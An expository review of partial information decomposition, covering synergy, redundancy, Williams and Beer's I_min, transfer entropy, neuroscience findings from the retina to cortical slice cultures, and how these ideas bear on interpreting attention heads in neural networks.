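# What two decades of information decomposition in neuroscience teach machine learning interpretability

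## What information decomposition measures

Information decomposition is a branch of information theory that deals with how several variables carry information about another variable. For example, two neurons in the visual cortex may both respond when a bar of light appears on a screen, or two parts of an artificial neural network may both vary with the word the network is about to produce. In both cases, researchers want to know whether the two provide the same information or together provide information that neither provides alone. Neuroscientists have worked on versions of this question since the 1990s, and researchers who study artificial networks have more recently adopted the same tools.

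*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy and redundancy with a pair of letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone. Information theorists use "synergy" for the information that the two letters provide only when combined. If both letters contain the same plain message, either is enough, and the repeated information is called "redundancy". A system can have synergy and redundancy at once, and Shannon's quantities then do not separate them.

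### Mutual information

The basic quantity is mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a variable Y whose outcomes y have probabilities p(y), the entropy in bits is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ 1/p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely pictures has 2 bits. Write H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who already knows X. The mutual information is then

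I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between X and Y is symmetric, and it is zero only when they are independent. It is therefore sensitive to any kind of dependence, including nonlinear relationships that a correlation coefficient can miss.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) describes an imaginary recording of three neurons. An experimenter shows one of four equally likely pictures: a blank screen, a short bar at place A, a short bar at place B, or a long bar that covers both places. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to anything at A, and neuron 3 responds to anything at B. Each neuron fires for two of the four pictures, so its response halves the possibilities and gives 1 bit about the picture. Neurons 1 and 3 together identify the picture and so give 2 bits. Neurons 1 and 2 together give only 1 bit, because they always respond alike.

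The answer also depends on the choice of target. Wibral and colleagues add a neuron that fires only when exactly one of neurons 1 and 3 fires, which happens only for a short bar. Neither neuron 1 nor neuron 3 alone gives any information about the added neuron, but together they predict it perfectly. So a pair of neurons is synergistic or redundant only with respect to a particular target.

### Three equations and four unknowns

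Partial information decomposition, or PID, turns these intuitions into bookkeeping. It takes a target Y and two sources X₁ and X₂, and splits the information that the sources jointly give about the target into four parts. Redundancy is the information that each source gives by itself. Each source may also have unique information, which it gives and the other does not. Synergy is the information available only to someone who observes the sources together. Three equations link these parts to ordinary mutual information:

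I(Y; X₁) = redundancy + unique₁

I(Y; X₂) = redundancy + unique₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) define each part by which mutual informations include it. Two sources have three mutual informations with the target, one for each source and one for both jointly. Redundancy is part of all three, a source's unique information is part of that source's and the joint one, and synergy is part of only the joint one.

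Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so the equations do not have a unique solution. Given any solution, subtracting d bits from each unique part and adding d bits to both redundancy and synergy leaves all three sums unchanged. Defining any one of the four parts would determine the other three, but Shannon's theory does not define any of them.

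The equations still limit the possible decompositions. The sum of each source's mutual information with the target, minus their joint mutual information with it, equals redundancy minus synergy. This difference, the co-information, can be calculated without choosing a definition of redundancy or synergy, and early studies of sensory neurons reported it on its own. If no part may be negative, redundancy also cannot exceed either source's mutual information with the target. Some later definitions allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) restates these limits as a line segment that contains every non-negative decomposition of a given pair of sources, with one number giving each decomposition's position.

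How long the segment is depends on the case. Three examples, each with sources that are fair bits, show the range.

In exclusive-or (XOR), the target is 1 when the two sources differ and 0 when they agree. Knowing either source alone leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each source gives 0 bits about the target, while the two together give 1 bit. A source that gives no information on its own can provide neither redundant nor unique information, so the whole bit must be synergy.

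If both sources are copies of a one-bit target, each gives 1 bit and the two together also give 1 bit. The co-information is 1 bit and redundancy cannot exceed 1 bit, so redundancy is 1 bit and the other terms are zero.

The target of an AND gate is 1 only when both sources are 1. With independent, fair binary sources, that happens in one case out of four, so the target's entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two sources together give all of it. If X₁ is 0, the target is certainly 0. If X₁ is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X₁ therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so X₁ gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, X₂ gives the same. The co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, but redundancy itself can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.311 bits.

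| Quantity, in bits | XOR | Copied bit | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from each source alone | 0 | 1 | 0.311 |
| Information from both together | 1 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.311 |
| Unique information, each source | 0 | 0 | 0.311 down to 0 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 | 0.189 to 0.5 |

The synergy of one of the simplest logical operations can vary by a factor of more than two even when the probabilities are known exactly, so more data would not reduce the variation.

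Researchers have defended both ends of the range. Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem*, argued that AND has zero redundancy because two independent sources have no information about each other and therefore nothing to share. That leaves 0.311 bits unique to each source and 0.189 bits of synergy. But when both inputs are 0, either one alone determines that the output is 0, and it seems reasonable to call that information redundant even though the inputs are independent. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, accordingly put the redundancy at 0.311 bits and attributed it to the mechanism that combines the sources rather than to correlation between them. Van Santen and colleagues consider both positions defensible, since the three mutual informations do not determine whether the 0.311 bits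 from one input are the same content as the 0.311 bits from the other.

### Williams and Beer's measure

The framework itself comes from Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, who closed the gap by defining redundancy. Their measure, I_min, works outcome by outcome. For each possible outcome y of the target, it takes the specific information that a source X gives about that outcome, which is the average fall in surprise at y for someone who learns X:

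I(Y = y; X) = Σ p(x | y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y | x)], summed over the values x

It then keeps the smallest value that any source gives about that outcome, and averages over outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(y) × min over sources of I(Y = y; Xᵢ)

The two sources have identical roles in AND, so the minimum is the value for either one. Each source gives 1 bit about the outcome 1, which has probability 1/4, and 0.082 bits about the outcome 0, which has probability 3/4. The weighted average is 0.311 bits, the highest redundancy possible for AND, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme et al., 2011) compares this result with older single-number measures, which can give only the difference between synergy and redundancy, 0.189 bits.

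Computing redundancy separately for each outcome matters when two sources give the same amount of information about different things. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, the target has three equally likely states, 0, 1 and 2. One source reveals whether the state is 2, the other reveals whether it is 1, and each gives 0.918 bits. A cruder rule that takes the smaller of the two totals would call all 0.918 bits redundant. I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each source, and a third of a bit of synergy. The redundancy corresponds to cutting three possibilities to two, which either source can do alone.

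However, I_min still compares only how much information each neuron gives, not whether it is the same information. Neurons 1 and 3 in the imaginary recording watch different places and respond independently. Each gives exactly 1 bit about each of the four pictures, so the minimum is always 1 bit, and I_min assigns the pair 1 bit of redundancy even though the two cells have nothing in common. Harder, Salge and Polani raised this objection soon after the original proposal. Researchers have since put forward at least 19 approaches, by Liardi and colleagues' count, without reaching a consensus.

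Neuroscientists have used information decomposition without an agreed definition of redundancy. Newman, Varley and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition*, report that most of the studies they review used I_min, and they acknowledge the criticism of it. A synergy value from those studies therefore depends on both the neurons and I_min's definition of redundancy.

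### Why most studies stop at two sources

With three sources, there are new kinds of parts that are neither plain redundancy nor plain synergy. For example, some information may be available from X₁ alone and also from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone. In general, each part is defined by which groups of sources suffice to obtain it. The only rule is that if a group suffices, any larger group containing it does too. Williams and Beer arranged these parts in a lattice, an ordering that runs from information every source provides on its own to information only the full set provides.

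The number of such lists grows extremely fast with the number of sources. *Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) identifies it as two less than a Dedekind number, a term in a well-known sequence in combinatorics. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352. Ordinary mutual information supplies only 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources. With six sources, that leaves 63 equations for more than 7.8 million unknowns, and the definition of redundancy has to supply the remaining constraints.

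Using more than two sources raises problems besides size. Some redundancy measures are defined only for two sources, and each extra binary source doubles the number of joint states whose probabilities an experimenter must estimate. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, also illustrate a logical problem with a known counterexample. In it, three sources carry one bit each; two of the bits are independent and fair, and the third is their XOR. The target consists of all three bits, so it holds 2 bits of information. Each of the three bits is available from its own source and also from the other two sources combined. Under the usual axioms, together with the requirement that independent sources share no information about a target that merely lists them, this produces three parts of 1 bit each, which add up to more than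 the target's 2 bits. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the lattice and that no choice of axioms will repair it in general.

Researchers with many variables mostly avoid computing the full decomposition. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) treats it as intractable from six variables upwards and lists the alternatives: compute only selected parts, use a reduced decomposition, compute a single number for the net balance, or decompose many small subsets and pool the results. Pooling over pairs takes little computation, but it misses information that only three or more variables together provide. For example, if the target is 1 whenever an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, no pair of bits gives any information about it, but all three together determine it completely.

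### Transfer entropy

So far the variables have been snapshots. Neurons act on one another over time, and a recording of their spikes raises the question of which cell influences which. The obvious approach is to compute the mutual information between one cell's activity now and another's a moment later. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, pointed out what is wrong with it: two cells with a shared history or a common input will show delayed mutual information even if nothing passes between them. Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, counts only what the sender's past adds to a prediction from the receiver's own past. For a sender X and a receiver Y,

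T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ)

where the bar means "for someone who already knows", and Xₜ and Yₜ may each cover several earlier time steps. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction.

*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) applies PID to transfer entropy in two ways. One treats the sender's past and the receiver's own past as the two sources, with the receiver's next state as the target. Transfer entropy then equals the sender's unique information plus the synergy between the two pasts. Conditioning on the receiver's past removes redundancy, as Schreiber intended, but it also adds synergy.

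Two toy systems both have a transfer entropy of 1 bit, but for different reasons. In one, the receiver copies a random sender at every step, and all of the transfer entropy is unique information. In the other, the receiver switches its state whenever the sender is 1 and otherwise keeps it. All of the transfer entropy is then synergy, because the sender's value helps predict the receiver's next state only when combined with the receiver's current state. Williams and Beer found something close to the switching case in heart rate and breathing data from a patient with sleep apnea, which Schreiber had also analysed. The unique information was consistent with zero in both directions. The influence that transfer entropy detected depended on the receiver's state, and heart rate appeared to influence breathing mostly when chest volume was low.

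The other application has two senders and one receiver. It conditions on the receiver's past, as before, and divides the information that the two senders jointly add into redundant, unique and synergistic transfer. It suits triads, which are two sending neurons with significant transfer entropy to one receiving neuron. Triads are by far the most common unit of analysis in the work that Newman and colleagues survey. If the two senders are perfectly synchronised, the transfer is wholly redundant, and only an intervention can show which of them drives the receiver.

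Transfer entropy does not measure causal influence, even with a single sender, although its name suggests that it does. Wibral and colleagues give the example of a cracked record. While the record plays normally, information passes from the groove to the listener's auditory nerve. Once the needle skips and repeats the same few bars, the nerve's own past activity predicts what comes next. Transfer entropy then falls to zero, although the physical chain from groove to nerve has hardly changed.

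### What interpretability research might want from this

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers that pass between its layers and the components that compute them. In a large language model, these components include attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Researchers often test what they can predict from a component's activity. They also often ablate the component, which means removing or disabling it, to see how the network's output changes.

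Both procedures can mislead when applied to one component at a time. If two heads carry the same information, ablating either may change very little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the output depends on the XOR of two heads, neither head predicts anything alone, and a search through single heads will miss both. A decomposition would in principle distinguish these cases from one in which a single head carries the information uniquely. Riedl and Rosas add that AI researchers already use the word "synergy" for several different things, including circuits that span several layers and interactions between attention heads, without a common criterion for comparing these claims. They propose PID as that criterion.

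Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) carried information decomposition over from brain research to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies it to the reasoning of such models. In this setting too, the method leaves the choice of redundancy measure open and is restricted to small groups of variables. Networks add another difficulty, because an outside observer may be able to read information from a component that the rest of the network does not use. Even a correct decomposition of what two heads reveal about an output therefore does not show whether they help to produce it.

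## Sensory neurons before 2010: one number for synergy and redundancy

Before Williams and Beer introduced PID in 2010, neuroscientists usually judged whether two neurons were synergistic or redundant from a single number, the co-information with its sign reversed. For responses R₁ and R₂ to a stimulus S, it is the joint information minus what each response gives alone:

net synergy = I(S; R₁, R₂) − I(S; R₁) − I(S; R₂)

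A negative value means net redundancy. *Multivariate information measures* traces the quantity to McGill's interaction information and notes that many neuroscientists called it "the synergy". The redundancy-synergy index extends the subtraction to larger groups by subtracting the sum of what each member gives about the target alone from what the whole group gives. Researchers who used these numbers often treated a pair as either synergistic or redundant, but not both.

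### From the retina to motor cortex

In the early 1990s, researchers recorded 28 pairs of neighbouring neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of rhesus monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. On average, 20% of the information a pair carried was redundant, and the pairs showed no sign of synergy. If every pair in a pool shares a fraction y of its information, the whole pool can carry at most 1/y times as much as one neuron, however many neurons it contains. At 20%, that limit is five times as much.

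In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) recorded from salamander ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They placed each retina on an electrode array, showed it short natural movies a hundred times or more, and counted how often each pattern of spikes and silences occurred. For 1,838 pairs of cells in four retinas, they expressed redundancy as a fraction of the less informative cell's information. Redundancy reached 50% in some neighbouring pairs, but most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together. The largest synergy was below 5%.

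A typical cell shared more than 5% of its information with about 114 others within half a millimetre. The sum of these overlaps implied that the population represents each cell's information roughly ten times over. Flickering checkerboards, which have almost none of the spatial regularity of natural scenes, gave nearly the same figure, so most of the overlap comes from the retina's own circuitry. The tenfold figure is an extrapolation from measurements on pairs and an assumed cell density, and it falls to six if only overlaps above 10% are counted.

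Reich, Mechler and Victor (2001), in *Independent and Redundant Information in Nearby Cortical Neurons*, analysed clusters of up to six neurons in monkey primary visual cortex (V1). The neurons were almost independent when the analysis kept track of which neuron fired each spike, but redundant when it added their spikes together. Summing the spikes lost information, and more of it in larger clusters.

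The target can also be behavior. Narayanan, Kimchi and Laubach (2005), in *Redundancy and synergy of neuronal ensembles in motor cortex*, tested how well groups of neurons in rats predicted performance on a reaction-time task. About 23% of two-neuron groups were synergistic, whereas 99% of eight-neuron groups were redundant. Groups could still predict performance after losing many neurons, and the neurons that predicted best individually were not necessarily those that added most to a group's predictions.

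Part of that shift with group size is arithmetic, because a group cannot give more information than the target contains, while the sum of the single-neuron terms keeps growing. Suppose a behaviour has two equally likely outcomes, so it contains 1 bit, and each of eight neurons gives 0.2 bits about it. The single-neuron terms add up to 1.6 bits, so the index must show at least 0.6 bits of net redundancy, even if some of the neurons interact synergistically. Rolls, Treves and Tovee found a similar limit in temporal cortex. Each neuron added only 60% of the information it carried alone, and they attributed the shortfall to using only 20 stimuli, a set that contains at most 4.3 bits.

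### Correlation, coding and decoding

By the early 2000s, neuroscientists disagreed about what such numbers implied. There were three separate questions: whether two neurons are correlated, whether the correlation raises or lowers the information they jointly carry, and whether someone decoding their activity needs to know about the correlation. Researchers had used evidence about one to settle another.

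Responses can be correlated because both neurons prefer similar stimuli, which neuroscientists call signal correlation. They can also be correlated because the neurons share inputs that vary from one presentation of the same stimulus to the next, which is noise correlation. An equivalent form of the subtraction shows how the two combine:

net synergy = I(R₁; R₂ | S) − I(R₁; R₂)

The term before the minus sign measures how well one response predicts the other when the stimulus is known, so it reflects only noise correlation. The term after it measures the same thing when the stimulus is unknown. Neither term can be negative, so net synergy requires noise correlation. Researchers who combine cells from separate recording sessions have to assume there is no noise correlation, so they can find only redundancy or independence.

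Noise correlation does not guarantee synergy, though. In an example with two neurons and two equally likely stimuli, neither neuron fires for stimulus B, and each fires half the time for stimulus A. In one version, exactly one of them fires whenever A appears. Each neuron alone gives 0.311 bits about the stimulus, while the pair identifies it perfectly and gives 1 bit, so the net synergy is 0.377 bits. In the other version, both neurons fire or both stay silent. The pair gives the same 0.311 bits as either neuron alone, so the net synergy is −0.311 bits. The strength of the noise correlation is 0.5 bits in both versions.

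Nirenberg and Latham proposed a different measure, ΔI, for the decoding question. An observer knows how each neuron responds to each stimulus but assumes there is no noise correlation, and uses the real responses to estimate the probability of each stimulus. ΔI measures how far these estimates are from the correct probabilities, as the average number of extra yes/no questions the observer would need to identify the stimulus. In the version where exactly one neuron fires for A, the observer interprets every spike correctly. After silence from both neurons, the observer gives B a probability of 80% when it should be 100%. ΔI is therefore 0.161 bits, less than half the net synergy. The observer would still identify every stimulus correctly by always picking the likelier one.

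Both sides cited another toy case, in which three pictures are equally likely and each of two neurons fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes. The two counts are 1 and 2 for the first picture, 0 and 2 for the second, and 0 and 1 for the third, and chance decides which neuron has which count. One neuron's count rules out one picture and so gives 0.585 bits. Both counts together identify the picture and give 1.585 bits, so the net synergy is 1.585 − 2 × 0.585 = 0.415 bits. Yet ΔI is zero, because an observer who ignores the correlation can still identify every picture. If the counts are 1 and 2, for example, the 1 rules out the second picture and the 2 rules out the third, which leaves the first.

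Critics of ΔI thought this showed that the measure misses a real interaction. Its defenders thought it showed that net synergy does not indicate whether decoding requires knowledge of correlations. Both were right about their own question, because the neurons carry more information together than separately, and a decoder can extract all of it using tables made for one neuron at a time.

The critics also found cases in which ΔI exceeds all the information that the neurons carry, so they argued that it cannot measure the information lost. In reply, its defenders proved that ΔI is an upper bound on the loss. They considered messages written as long sequences of stimuli, and compared how many messages a receiver could tell apart with the correct probabilities and with the simplified ones. The difference is at most ΔI bits per stimulus. An upper bound on the loss can exceed the total information,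 so the critics' cases show that the bound is sometimes loose. A ΔI of zero still guarantees that ignoring the correlations loses no information.

The distinction resolves an apparent conflict over the retina. Nirenberg and colleagues used ΔI to conclude that ganglion cells are largely independent encoders. Puchalla and colleagues objected that redundancy is the direct test of independence, and they measured redundancy of up to 50%. Two cells that prefer the same stimuli can be highly redundant without any noise correlation, and ΔI is then zero. In several recordings analyzed by 2005, ΔI was about a tenth of the total information or less, but that result is about decoding and does not show that the neurons are independent.

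### Equal amounts cancel

Even as a measure of joint coding, net synergy has a basic flaw. It subtracts redundancy from synergy, so equal amounts of the two cancel. James and Crutchfield constructed two systems, called dyadic and triadic, that show this problem. Each has two sources and a target, and each of these variables holds two bits made from fair coin flips.

The dyadic system has three independent coin flips, a, b and c. One source holds a and b, the other holds b and c, and the target holds a and c, so each source supplies a different bit of the target. In the triadic system, both sources and the target hold the same flip. Each source also holds a private flip, and the target's other bit is the XOR of the two private flips. Either source alone gives the shared bit, but the XOR requires both.

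| Quantity, in bits | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Information from each source alone | 1 | 1 |
| Information from both together | 2 | 2 |
| Net synergy | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy, on the natural reading | 0 | 1 |
| Unique information, each source | 1 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 |

Every entropy and every mutual information among the three variables is the same in the two systems, so any formula built from those quantities gives the same result for both. The lower half of the table depends on knowing which bits are the same. Van Santen and colleagues call one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy the natural choice for the triadic system, because the shared bit and the XOR bit are different bits.

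PID allows that answer but does not guarantee it. Because I_min compares amounts of information, not content, it gives each system 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

A related cancellation occurs in real neurons. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) computed the information in particular firing patterns rather than the average over all of them. In salamander retinas shown a movie, a single spike conveyed on average 3.6 bits about when in the movie it occurred. Two cells firing within 10 milliseconds of each other conveyed 5.3 bits, less than two separate spikes would convey in total, so synchronous firing was redundant. A spike in one cell with silence in the other was mostly synergistic. Synchronous spikes were relatively rare and spike-with-silence patterns relatively common, and their contributions partly cancelled,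 so earlier pairwise averages had shown only mild redundancy.

### What later recordings confirmed

The finding that neighbouring neurons are usually a little redundant has held up fairly well. Schneidman and colleagues cite reports from several laboratories of weak redundancy between pairs in the retina and in visual, somatosensory, auditory, motor and frontal areas. Their own recordings extended the retinal result from salamanders to guinea pigs, with 902 pairs of cells, although much of the team was the same as in 2005. However, in *The role of correlations in direction and contrast coding*, Montani, Kohn and colleagues found that pairs in primary visual cortex were typically weakly synergistic. It is safer to say that pairs are close to independent, and that whether they are redundant or synergistic can depend on the stimulus and the analysis.

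Evidence from the motion-sensitive visual area MT also supported tracking individual neurons. A code that recorded which cells fired and which stayed silent carried twice as much information about movement as the average spike count of the same cells. The tenfold redundancy of the retina has been tested less. *Clustering of Neural Activity* (2020) still gives that figure for the salamander, but it cites an existing estimate rather than measuring the redundancy again.

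In the 1950s and early 1960s, Attneave and Barlow proposed that sensory systems remove redundancy, since repeating a message wastes neurons and spikes. If each stage removes some of it, redundancy should fall from early sensory areas to late ones. Researchers recording along the auditory pathway reported what they called the first direct evidence of such a fall. However, they combined cells recorded at different times, so their results could not include any contribution from noise correlation, and in one version of the analysis the fall appeared only in groups of more than ten cells.

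Later work does not show a general decline in redundancy. *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* (2025) compared the auditory midbrain with two later stages, the thalamus and the cortex. Adding neurons soon stopped improving prediction in the later stages but not in the midbrain, the opposite of what we would expect if redundancy fell. This may be because the electrodes sampled cells tuned to similar frequencies in the thalamus and cortex, but crossed a wide range of frequencies in the midbrain. A difference between areas can therefore reflect which cells the experimenters sampled.

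Comparisons in other senses do not show that redundancy falls at later stages of processing. In the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals, *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* (2015) found very little redundancy, because information grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons. But earlier recordings from the rat's somatosensory cortex, the next stage, had found that redundancy between cells serving the same whisker averaged 20% of their joint information. In vision, Puchalla and colleagues point out that Reich's group, using the same definition of redundancy, found values of up to about 50% between V1 cells, which match the highest values in the retina. These comparisons cross species, stimuli and methods, so they cannot establish that redundancy rises either.

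Redundancy can also change within a single area. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) followed neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, while two monkeys learned to tell orientations apart. Redundancy began near zero and rose over weeks of training, until each neuron shared roughly half its information with the other recorded neurons. Individual neurons also came to carry more information, so the population did not lose any.

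Liu and colleagues measured linear Fisher information, which quantifies how precisely the responses distinguish similar stimuli. Two similarly tuned neurons with independent noise count as redundant when information is measured in bits, but not when it is measured this way, so the V4 values cannot be compared with the earlier percentages. The change over training is still informative, because they used the same measure throughout. Late in training, they compared the same neurons on the same day during the task and during passive viewing. Redundancy was significantly higher during the task in three of the four combinations of monkey and task, so it depended on both what the animal was doing and how the area was wired.

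## Twenty-five slice cultures and the four studies built on them

The sensory studies took a stimulus or an animal's behaviour as the target. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at Indiana University and their collaborators published four papers in which the target was whether another neuron was about to spike. They used PID, so they could report synergy separately from redundancy, and asked which positions in a network of neurons are associated with high synergy. All four papers use data from the same 25 pieces of cultured mouse cortex.

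### From a slice of cortex to a synergy value

The researchers sliced the brains of six-day-old mice and kept the slices alive for two to four weeks. These organotypic cultures preserve much of the cortex's layered structure and local wiring, but they have no sensory input, so all their activity is spontaneous. The researchers recorded each slice for an hour on an array of 512 electrodes, spaced 60 micrometres apart over an area of about 0.9 by 1.9 millimetres. They sampled the signals 20,000 times a second, often enough to resolve the delay of a few milliseconds between one neuron's spike and its effect on the next.

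An electrode picks up several nearby cells, and several electrodes pick up the same cell. The researchers therefore had to assign each spike to a neuron by the shape of its waveform on neighbouring electrodes, a step called spike sorting. Timme, Ito and colleagues (2016), in *High-Degree Neurons Feed Cortical Computations*, also dropped any neuron that fired fewer than 100 times in the hour. That left 7,735 neurons, about 309 per recording, with an average rate of 2.1 spikes a second. The researchers estimate that the array covered roughly 10,000 neurons in each slice, so the recordings capture about 3% of them.

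To find out which neurons predict which, the researchers divided the hour into short time bins, noted whether each neuron spiked in each bin, and computed the transfer entropy for every ordered pair of neurons. They estimated the probabilities by counting over the whole hour, which assumes that the statistics of the activity don't change during that time. This assumption fits the cultures poorly, because they fire in bursts that typically last between 1 and 10 seconds, with gaps of about 10 seconds.

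Transfer entropy estimated from a finite recording is almost never exactly zero, so the researchers needed a null model. For each pair of neurons, they made 5,000 copies of the data with every spike moved by a small random amount. This jittering preserves each neuron's firing rate and the slow rise and fall of bursts but destroys precise timing between neurons. They kept a connection only if fewer than 5 of the 5,000 copies had a higher transfer entropy than the real data.

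Few pairs of neurons passed the test. In one network of 286 neurons, Faber, Timme and colleagues (2019) kept 480 of 81,510 possible connections (*Computation is concentrated in rich clubs of local cortical networks*). If none of the neurons were related, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would let through about 82 of those pairs by chance. The true number of chance connections is probably lower, because Timme, Ito and colleagues (2014) found fewer connections than the threshold allows when they applied the same test to 400 simulated neurons that fired independently (*Multiplex Networks of Cortical and Hippocampal Neurons Revealed at Different Timescales*).

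A connection in these papers is a statistical prediction and need not correspond to a synapse. An unrecorded neuron can produce such a connection by driving two recorded neurons at slightly different delays. The method also detects excitation more easily than inhibition, because the neurons fire so rarely that an extra spike stands out more than a missing one.

The researchers then listed every triad of two senders and a receiver. They computed redundancy with Williams and Beer's I_min, conditioned on the receiver's own past, and obtained synergy by subtraction:

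synergy = T(X₁, X₂ → Y) − T(X₁ → Y) − T(X₂ → Y) + redundancy

The term T(X₁, X₂ → Y) is the information that the pasts of both senders together add to a prediction of the receiver's next state. The synergy was then divided by the receiver's entropy. A neuron that fires 2.1 times a second has an entropy of about 0.022 bits per millisecond, so a normalised synergy of 0.01 is 1% of that, or about 0.00022 bits per millisecond.

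They repeated the analysis at overlapping timescales of 0.05–3, 1.6–6.4 and 3.5–14 milliseconds, which cover most of the usual range of synaptic delays. The 2016 paper used only the two longer ones.

### Hubs and rich clubs

In 2016, Timme and colleagues found that in most recordings, a triad's synergy correlated positively with the out-degree of its senders (their number of outgoing connections). They had first tested the receiver's in-degree (its number of incoming connections), since a neuron with more inputs has more to combine and might be expected to show more synergy. Those correlations clustered around zero across recordings.

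Triads include only two senders, so analyzing them could miss cases where neurons with many inputs combined three or more at once. Computing the full decomposition for larger groups was impractical, but an upper limit on one part of it is easy to compute. Synergy that requires all n senders cannot exceed the information gained by adding the last sender to the other n − 1. The researchers computed this gain for up to six senders and found that it stayed level or fell as the group grew. They concluded that higher-order synergy did not dominate in neurons with many inputs. However, the limit applies only to synergy that requires every sender in the group, and a decomposition with many sources has many other terms.

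A neuron's high out-degree may partly reflect a high firing rate, and the 2016 correlations do not separate the two. Timme and colleagues had found in 2014 that neurons with higher firing rates in these recordings have more detected connections, especially at short timescales. A neuron that fires more often supplies more data, so its weak connections are more likely to pass the jitter test.

The 2016 paper also includes a model with 20 sending and 20 receiving neurons, in which connections moved according to simple rules. A Hebbian rule, which connects neurons that tend to be in the same state, did not reproduce the pattern until the researchers added a penalty for senders that already had many outputs. But they had tuned the penalty to match the pattern, and its best value fell from 1.75 to 0.3 when they doubled the number of neurons. A rule based on firing rates also matched the pattern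 qualitatively. The researchers present the model as a source of hypotheses.

A count of connections treats a barely significant one the same as a strong one. Faber and colleagues used connection strengths instead, and asked whether synergy concentrates in rich clubs, groups of strongly connected neurons that connect to one another more than expected by chance. They defined a neuron's richness as the total transfer entropy of its incoming and outgoing connections. For each richness threshold, they summed the strengths of the connections among the neurons above it and divided by the sum of the same number of the network's strongest connections. They compared this ratio with its value after shuffling the network's connections. Every network had a significant rich club at several thresholds, and these clubs typically contained from the top 10% to the top 50% of the neurons.

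The main comparison used one significant threshold per network, chosen at random. Triads whose receiver was in the rich club had a mean normalised synergy of 0.027, compared with 0.01 for the rest. Triads with all three neurons in the club had the most synergy. Receivers in the rich club accounted for 87.7% of the synergy in a typical network.

The rich club's 88% share of synergy comes mostly from the number of triads whose receivers are in the club, and less from the extra synergy in each. A rich club can include half the neurons, and well-connected neurons belong to more triads. If synergy per triad is 2.7 times as high inside the club, a synergy share of 87.7% implies that around 70% of the triads have their receiver there. This estimate is rough because medians across networks do not combine exactly. Faber and colleagues found that the club's share of synergy exceeded its share of triads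 at every significant threshold.

The result could also be circular. Transfer entropy defines the rich club, and synergy is part of the joint transfer entropy, so strong connections might produce high synergy automatically. To test this, the researchers shuffled spike times in a way that preserved each sender's transfer entropy but disrupted the joint firing of the two senders. At two of the three timescales, the shuffled data still had more synergy inside the rich club than outside, so high transfer entropy alone can produce a rich-club effect. But the observed synergy in the club was higher than in the shuffled data, significantly so in 66 of the 75 networks.

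That result shows that the rich club has more synergy than its transfer entropy explains, but not that this excess is larger inside the club than outside. A separate regression comes closer to showing that, because the synergy left after removing what the total strength of a receiver's inputs could predict was still higher in the rich club.

The excess is probably modest, because the ratio of synergy to transfer entropy was almost the same everywhere. The median ratio was 0.239, and at the middle timescale it was 0.238 inside the rich club and 0.245 outside. Rich-club neurons therefore had more synergy mainly because they received more information. Faber and colleagues infer that information flow drives computation. The correlation is consistent with that, but the choice of redundancy measure could also explain it.

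They describe I_min as effectively assuming the most redundancy possible. Suppose one sender gives 0.05 bits about the receiver's next state, another gives 0.02, and the two together give 0.07. If the senders share no information, the synergy is zero. If they share as much as possible, the redundancy is 0.02 bits and the synergy is 0.07 − 0.05 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.02 bits. Two senders whose contributions simply add up can therefore appear synergistic, by an amount equal to the weaker sender's transfer entropy. Synergy would then rise with transfer entropy even if the receiver did nothing special with the combination. The same thing happened with the two independent neurons in the imaginary recording of bars.

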